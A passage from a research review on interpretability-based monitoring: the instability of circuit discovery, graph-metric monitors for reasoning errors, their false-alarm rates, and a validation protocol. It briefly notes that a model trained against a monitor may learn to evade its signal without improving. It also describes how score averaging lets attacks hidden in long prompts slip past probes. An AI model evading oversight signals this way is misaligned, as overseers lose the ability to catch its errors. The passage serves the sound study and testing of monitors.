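Wu and colleagues reduced the variation from resampling. The standard method gradually changes one prompt into another and multiplies the total change in an activation by the average sensitivity of the output to it. Their method instead multiplies the change at each step by the sensitivity at that step, then adds the results. Suppose the output's sensitivity to an activation is 1 in the first of two steps and 0 in the second, and the activation changes only in the second step, by 4. The standard score is 4 × 0.5 = 2, while the new score is 0, which is correct. Circuits from new samples overlapped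 at least as much with this method as with the standard one, and often more.

### Changing many settings at once

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts of how a model reaches its decisions. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach decisions. The test case was GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences such as "Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to" with the right name.

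Mahale preregistered the plan and varied seven choices, including the discovery method, how edges were disabled, the performance measure and the prompts. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold for inclusion. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about which layers contributed most and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was that a distributed circuit in the early layers was responsible (41.1%), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%).

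To decide whether such evidence is good enough to file, Mahale proposes a "filability" criterion:

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the share of combinations that support the most common claim, and $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement a regulator would tolerate. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the combinations would have to agree, about twice the share that did. Under this rule, the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct, but someone still has to decide which ones are defensible enough to include.

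Standardizing one choice would still leave much of the disagreement. Standardizing the performance measure, the most influential choice, lowered it only to 59.4%. Standardizing any other choice lowered it by at most about three percentage points.

Circuit size explained much more. Among circuits with the same number of edges, claims differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size, so real circuits are more stable than chance. When circuits were not matched by size, real ones looked less stable than random ones, with claims differing in 73.2% of pairs compared with 67.7%. This happened because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges includes every component and always leads to the same claim. Graph size could similarly distort a comparison of structural metrics.

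Mahale tested only one small model on one task. More than half of the circuits came from one of the four performance measures, because the threshold excluded many circuits from the other three. The exact percentages would probably differ with another set of options.

Very low overlaps can also look worse than they are when the circuits are small. In one of Méloux and colleagues' comparisons, changing the scoring method reduced the overlap to 0.071, but the two circuits had only nine and six edges and shared one. If they had shared four, the overlap would have been 0.36.

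### Different circuits for one mechanism

Two circuits can look different but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the text. They grouped the words by how common each was in the models' training data. Circuits extracted repeatedly from the same group of words had an average overlap of 0.79 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest.

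Edges found for only one group of words, such as rare words, improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own. If rare and common words used different mechanisms, these edges should have helped mainly with their own group. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the discovery method returns one of many circuits that do the same job. They call it an open question whether this also applies to circuits of features.

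Mahale disputes that this explains the instability in GPT-2. Pairs of circuits tended to have similar accuracy, but they were right on the same prompts hardly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.015). This shows that the circuits were not interchangeable, but it doesn't prove that they used different mechanisms. The smallest circuits were only about 51% accurate, so many of them may not have captured any working mechanism. The largest were 95% accurate, so a low kappa for them means only that their few errors fell on different prompts.

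Another possibility is that a model really has several mechanisms for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternatives by penalizing overlap with a circuit they had already found. On the task that Mahale used, they got two circuits that always chose the right name but shared only 96 of 2,351 edges. The penalty lowers the overlap compared with an ordinary search, but the result still shows that different circuits can be perfectly accurate on the same task.

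Researchers can also make the method itself more stable. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the data. In its main tests on image models, it keeps only components that appear in more than 95% of the resulting circuits, with a margin for sampling error. When the researchers repeated this procedure with 40 seeds for each of 100 image categories, the final circuits had an average overlap of 0.973.

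This is much higher than the other figures in this section, but the test was easier because each category had the same 50 images every time and the seed determined only which subsets the method drew. The formal guarantee in these tests covers changing a single image. Anani and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 small, where the circuits kept their accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer edges on familiar kinds of prompts. They don't report how much those circuits overlap across seeds.

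### When edges change but a metric does not

These overlap figures don't measure how stable a structural metric is. Retraining the transcoders could replace every feature in a graph and leave its density and path lengths unchanged. Small changes to the edges can also change a metric a lot. In the invented graph described earlier, pruning removed three of nine edges, and the most central node fell to the bottom of the centrality ranking.

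Mahale's results suggest that summarizing a graph reduces disagreement, but not enough. The claims, which summarize a circuit's size and location, agreed far more often than the edges did but still differed in most pairs. The study also comes closest to measuring the stability of a structural metric, because it broke down the variation in circuit size by its causes. About 79% of that variation came from particular combinations of how edges were disabled and which prompts supplied the replacement signals. The choice of performance measure, which affected the claims most, accounted for less than 1%. Researchers therefore can't assume that the choices that most affect size also most affect other metrics.

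In one example, Parekh started with a small core graph and added back weaker edges to produce several larger versions of the same attribution graph. The paper includes enough detail about this example to calculate density and average degree, but Parekh didn't measure centrality, modularity or path length.

| Version | Nodes | Edges | Share of edge weight kept | Density | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
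| Core | 61 | 625 | 0.78 | 0.171 | 20.5 |
| Compact | 942 | 9,546 | 0.91 | 0.011 | 20.3 |
| Trimmed | 1,045 | 18,690 | 0.94 | 0.017 | 35.8 |
| Full | 1,184 | 36,350 | 0.96 | 0.026 | 61.4 |

Density falls to a sixteenth from the core version to the compact one, while the average degree hardly changes. Both rise considerably from the compact version to the full one. A monitor trained on one version would probably fail on another.

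But a monitor that always builds its graphs the same way might not have a problem. If looser pruning divided the density of every graph by 16, the graphs for right and wrong answers would still rank in the same order by density, so the AUROC wouldn't change. The way the graphs are built affects detection only if it changes how the prompts rank, and one example isn't enough to tell whether it does.

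### How to measure the stability of a metric

The studies in this section don't report how consistently centrality, modularity or path length rank prompts across different pipelines. Researchers could measure this with the intraclass correlation (ICC) that brain researchers use for repeated scans. Prompts would take the place of people, and pipelines the place of scans. Two versions of the ICC would be useful:

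$$ICC_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{V_p}{V_p + V_e} \qquad\qquad ICC_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{V_p}{V_p + V_c + V_e}$$

Here $V_p$ is the variance between prompts, $V_c$ is the variance between the pipelines' averages, and $V_e$ is the remaining variance, which arises when changing the pipeline affects some prompts more than others.

Suppose three prompts have average path lengths of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 with one pipeline and 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 with another. The second pipeline adds one step to each average, so $V_p$ is 0.16, $V_c$ is 0.5 and $V_e$ is zero. Consistency is 1, but agreement is only 0.24. A finding that wrong answers have longer paths would hold with both pipelines, but an alarm threshold of 2.9 would flag none of the prompts with the first pipeline and all of them with the second. If the second pipeline had ranked the prompts in the opposite order, both ICCs would be zero.

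For a full test, researchers could build 54 graphs for each of several hundred prompts, one for every combination of two transcoder types, three seeds and nine pruning settings. Estimating the variance due to each choice separately would show which ones they need to standardize.

A metric that only reflects prompt length could also have a high ICC. Comparing prompts of similar length, or adjusting for the number of nodes, would show whether the metric is stable apart from the effect of length.

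The researchers should also calculate the AUROC for each pipeline. Further training of Zhao and colleagues' transcoders hardly changed the AUROC on the Boolean problems, which is encouraging, but further training changes transcoders less than retraining them from a new seed. Zhao and colleagues also retrained the classifier, and this retraining could have compensated for changes in the metrics.

Testing thresholds takes very little compute, but each seed requires a new set of transcoders. Three seeds would take about 630 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, by Ameisen and colleagues' estimate.

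## How would a graph-metric monitor perform in use, and how should it be tested first?

Most of a graph-metric monitor's alarms would be false. If Zhao and colleagues' classifier had to catch 95% of wrong steps, about 3% of its alarms would be correct on arithmetic, 8% on school math problems and 0.2% on Boolean problems. People can't rely on a monitor this weak alone, but they can use it to choose which cases to read first. No one seems to have run one on live traffic, so these figures come from test data and could well be worse in practice.

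### From a published score to a number of alarms

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. It depends on the share of bad cases that the monitor catches ($c$), the share of good cases that it wrongly flags ($f$) and the base rate ($b$), which is the share of all cases that are bad:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,b}{c\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Take 10,000 arithmetic steps. Zhao and colleagues found that 1.2% of such steps were wrong, which gives 120 wrong steps and 9,880 correct ones. A threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps finds 114 of them, but it also flags 37.09% of the correct ones, or about 3,665. The same calculation for all three tasks gives:

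| Task | Wrong steps per 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 114 | 3,665 | 3.0% |
| GSM8K | 660 | 627 | 7,436 | 7.8% |
| Boolean | 20 | 19 | 7,901 | 0.2% |

Precision is highest on GSM8K only because errors are more common there, at 6.6% of steps. A flagged step on GSM8K is only about 1.2 times as likely to contain an error as a randomly chosen one, compared with 2.5 times on arithmetic.

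Whether 3% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system automatically blocks every flagged step, it blocks 32 correct arithmetic steps for each wrong one. Automatic blocking makes sense only if an error does more than 32 times as much harm as a needless block.

Test sets often contain a much higher share of bad cases than ordinary use would. Half of Guo and colleagues' graphs came from wrong answers, and two thirds of the answers in Damianos and colleagues' study were hallucinations. If a detector catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 20% of good ones, 80% of its alarms will be correct on a test set with equal numbers of each, but fewer than 5% will be correct when only 1.2% of cases are bad.

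### What a stricter threshold would change

A higher threshold catches fewer errors but raises far fewer false alarms. Zhao and colleagues don't give the number of false alarms at other thresholds, but they report the average precision over all catch rates (the area under the precision-recall curve). It is 28.9% on arithmetic, 14.3% on GSM8K and 1.0% on the Boolean problems.

We can estimate performance at particular thresholds by assuming that the scores of right and wrong steps follow bell curves of equal width, separated by the distance the AUROC implies. This assumption reproduces the published FPR@95 to within about 5 percentage points on every task, and the average precision to within about 3. The table gives precision, with false alarms per 10,000 steps in parentheses.

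| Task | Catching 95% (published) | Catching 50% (estimate) | Catching 20% (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.0% (3,665) | 22% (208) | 55% (20) |
| GSM8K | 7.8% (7,436) | 13% (2,121) | 20% (522) |
| Boolean | 0.2% (7,901) | 0.6% (1,600) | 1.2% (332) |

On arithmetic, most of a strict monitor's alarms might be correct, but it would miss four of every five errors. On the other two tasks, most of its alarms would still be false.

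AUROC is a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds. On arithmetic, a random forest had almost the same AUROC as gradient boosting (0.930 against 0.925) but much higher average precision (43.7% against 28.9%). On the Boolean problems, the random forest had the highest average precision of the classifiers tested (4.5%), but it could catch 95% of the errors only by flagging every step. The best classifier therefore depends on how many errors the monitor has to catch.

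The shape of the graph matters little by this measure too. Removing density, centrality and path length lowers average precision on arithmetic only from 28.9% to 26.8%. Using graphs from before the model writes the step, which would give earlier warning, lowers average precision to 12.1%.

Even the published FPR@95 is slightly optimistic, because it uses the test labels to find the threshold that catches 95% of errors. In use, someone has to set the threshold beforehand, and it may then catch 85% or 99%.

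### Ranking cases for people to review

Triage, which means ranking cases so that people read the most suspicious ones first, requires much less of a metric than automatic action does. By the same bell-curve estimate, a reviewer who read the 100 highest-scoring of 10,000 arithmetic steps would find about 38 errors, compared with about one in a random 100. The figures would be about 30 against 7 on GSM8K, and about two against 0.2 on the Boolean problems. These estimates are rough because they depend on the extreme end of the curves, where the bell-curve assumption is least reliable.

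Reviewers could also use the ranking to decide which steps to skip. At the threshold that catches 95% of arithmetic errors, the 6,221 steps without an alarm contain only six errors, so reviewers could skip 62% of the steps at little risk. On GSM8K, they could skip only 19%.

A reviewer can't tell from a high score what to look for, because the failures that Tan and colleagues studied didn't fall into clear structural types. Reviewers should also read some randomly chosen low-scoring cases to find out what the ranking misses.

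Activation probes, another kind of monitor, show how triage can work at scale. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Because such requests are rare, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when setting thresholds. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks. Finding reasoning errors is a different task, but these results give an idea of the false-alarm rates that a deployed monitor needs.

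The probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. A graph metric would have to come late in such a sequence because building graphs takes so much computing. It would then handle only the cases that simpler signals couldn't settle, so its AUROC on all cases might overstate how much it would help.

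Language models can also do some of the reviewing. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built graphs of how Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, continued 1,000 text snippets from Wikipedia. GPT-5 mini described the features in each graph and grouped related ones. GPT-5.4 then scored each graph from 1 to 10 on criteria such as hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the scores to choose ten graphs to read themselves and found two of them interesting.

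One of the two graphs came from a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When allowed to keep writing, the model produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. In the other graph, several Academy Award categories were competing completions of a sentence.

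Annotating a heavily pruned graph with a language model cost about five cents, or roughly $50 for 1,000 graphs, while a person can take one to two hours to annotate one. A language model can therefore make a large collection manageable, but this work did not test misbehavior detection. Patel and colleagues kept only snippets where the model's top prediction matched the real next word, so the collection contained no wrong predictions. They also don't report reading a sample of the 990 rejected graphs, so the number of interesting ones among them is unknown. Their selection relied on what the features meant. A structural metric could help by choosing which graphs to annotate, but someone would have to show that it chooses better than chance.

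### What changes after deployment

The classifier's signal may not transfer to the new tasks that users bring. When Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on GSM8K and tested it on arithmetic, it had to flag 91.9% of correct steps to catch 95% of wrong ones. Precision would be 1.2%, the same as flagging steps at random. Training on arithmetic and testing on GSM8K gives a precision of 6.6%, also no better than random. Even these figures assume that someone has labeled enough of the new task to reset the threshold.

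Precision can also change even if the monitor works as well as before. If users start asking easier questions, the model will make fewer errors and a larger share of alarms will be false.

An updated model needs its own transcoders, and the old threshold may not suit the graphs built with them. Before switching, the developers should run a fixed set of labeled prompts through the new model and pipeline, relabel the outputs, retrain the classifier if necessary and reset the threshold.

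At the 95% setting, a correct ten-step arithmetic solution would trigger at least one false alarm about 99% of the time if the steps were independent. Long agent runs, in which a model works through a task over thousands of tokens, create many more chances for false alarms. Under the same assumption, even a monitor that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of steps would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of faultless 1,000-step runs.

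Averaging the scores over the run avoids this but can hide a brief problem. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple probe that averages its score over all tokens. It missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long prompts, which could contain close to a million tokens of mostly harmless code. A probe that used the highest scores instead missed 0.4% of attacks in long prompts but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. The probe they selected averages its score over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. A graph monitor would need a similar rule for combining the scores of many graphs, and the studies so far haven't tested one.

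Finally, if developers train a model to avoid a monitor's alarms, it may learn to avoid the signal without behaving any better.

### A validation protocol

Medicine has long experience with prediction models that look good in one study and fail in the next. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about such models. It doesn't set a minimum performance, so the pass marks below are only examples. A team should choose its own before seeing any results, based on how much harm a missed case or a false alarm would do.

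| Step | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the behavior and label it | Independent labelers agree with a kappa of at least 0.6 |
| 2. Fix the pipeline in advance | A public, dated plan and a single run on the test data |
| 3. Repeat with other defensible pipelines | AUROC within 0.05 of the main result in 80% of them |
| 4. Compare with cheap signals | Graph metrics add at least 0.02 to AUROC, with a 95% interval above zero |
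| 5. Test on unseen tasks and a second model | Better than the cheap signals on at least 9 of 10 tasks in each model |
| 6. Report precision at the expected base rate | 50% for automatic action, or ten times the base rate for review |
| 7. Have another group repeat the test | AUROC no more than 0.05 lower |

Poor labels of misbehavior can make every later result meaningless. In one assessment of psychiatric diagnosis, clinicians agreed on major depression with a kappa of only 0.28. Yet 30 published brain-imaging models predicted the diagnosis with an average accuracy of 87%, which is suspiciously high for such an inconsistent label. The definition of a misbehavior should also say which similar behaviors don't count. A test for deception has to distinguish lying from role-play or from keeping a password secret, just as a test for depression has to distinguish it from other mood disorders.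 Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report whether the people who judged the outcome were blinded. Here that would mean hiding the graph metrics from the labelers, who might otherwise look harder for mistakes in outputs with high scores.

To prevent cherry-picking, the test plan should specify in advance the transcoders, the token to trace, the pruning, the metrics, the classifier and the alarm threshold. It should also justify the number of independent examples. An outside party could hold the test data and accept only one submission, as the organizers of some machine-learning contests do.

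Rerunning the analysis with other reasonable pipeline settings shows whether the result depends on one unlucky choice. Mahale's filability criterion is a similar check for circuits. The team should also list these settings in the plan, because otherwise it could later omit those that gave bad results.

Comparing a graph monitor with simple signals guards against using an elaborate method to measure one of them. In a contest to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from brain scans, the most accurate model seems to have relied largely on how much people moved in the scanner. Another model appeared to detect autism from brain responses to sounds, but it did no better than chance once researchers controlled for eye blinks. For a graph monitor, the obvious signals to check are text length and the monitored model's confidence.

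**Unseen tasks and a second model.** By early 2016, only about 9% of studies that used brain-imaging models to predict clinical outcomes had tested them on independent data. In those tests, accuracy held up well for Alzheimer's disease but fell markedly for psychosis, ADHD and pain, so nobody could have told from the original results which models would stay accurate on new data. The pass mark of 9 tasks out of 10 is strict, because a metric with a 50% chance of passing each task would pass at least 9 only about 1% of the time. The researchers should report every task separately, because a good average can hide a task on which the monitor fails.

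To estimate the monitor's precision, the team first has to estimate the base rate of misbehavior by labeling a random sample of real outputs. This takes many labels when misbehavior is rare. Even a sample of 1,000, if it contained 5 bad outputs, would give a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 1.2%. Precision would be several times higher at a base rate of 1.2% than at 0.2%, so the team should report it for both.

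A strict threshold also requires testing on many good outputs. If a monitor raises no false alarms on $n$ good outputs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about $3/n$. Suppose that 0.1% of outputs are bad and the monitor catches half of them. For half of its alarms to be right, it can flag at most 0.05% of good outputs, and confirming this would take at least 6,000 good outputs with no false alarms.

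By the earlier estimates, Zhao and colleagues' classifier would meet the example mark for review on arithmetic, narrowly miss it on the Boolean problems and fall well short on GSM8K. But these results are for familiar tasks, and the classifier's poor transfer suggests it wouldn't pass the previous step.

Replication by a second group may reveal mistakes that the first group repeated in every test, such as a flaw in its labels or code. By early 2016, researchers had tested about 40 brain-imaging models on new samples, but had tested only two of them more broadly, across laboratories and scanners. Collins and colleagues ask for enough detail, such as the code or the full formula, for others to run the model on new cases. Zhao and colleagues have released their code, labeled data and transcoders, so another group could start with their study.

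That group should first test the original classifier and threshold, unchanged, on its own data, then retrain the classifier. If only the retrained version works, graph metrics contain information about errors, but every new user would have to collect labels before the monitor was useful.
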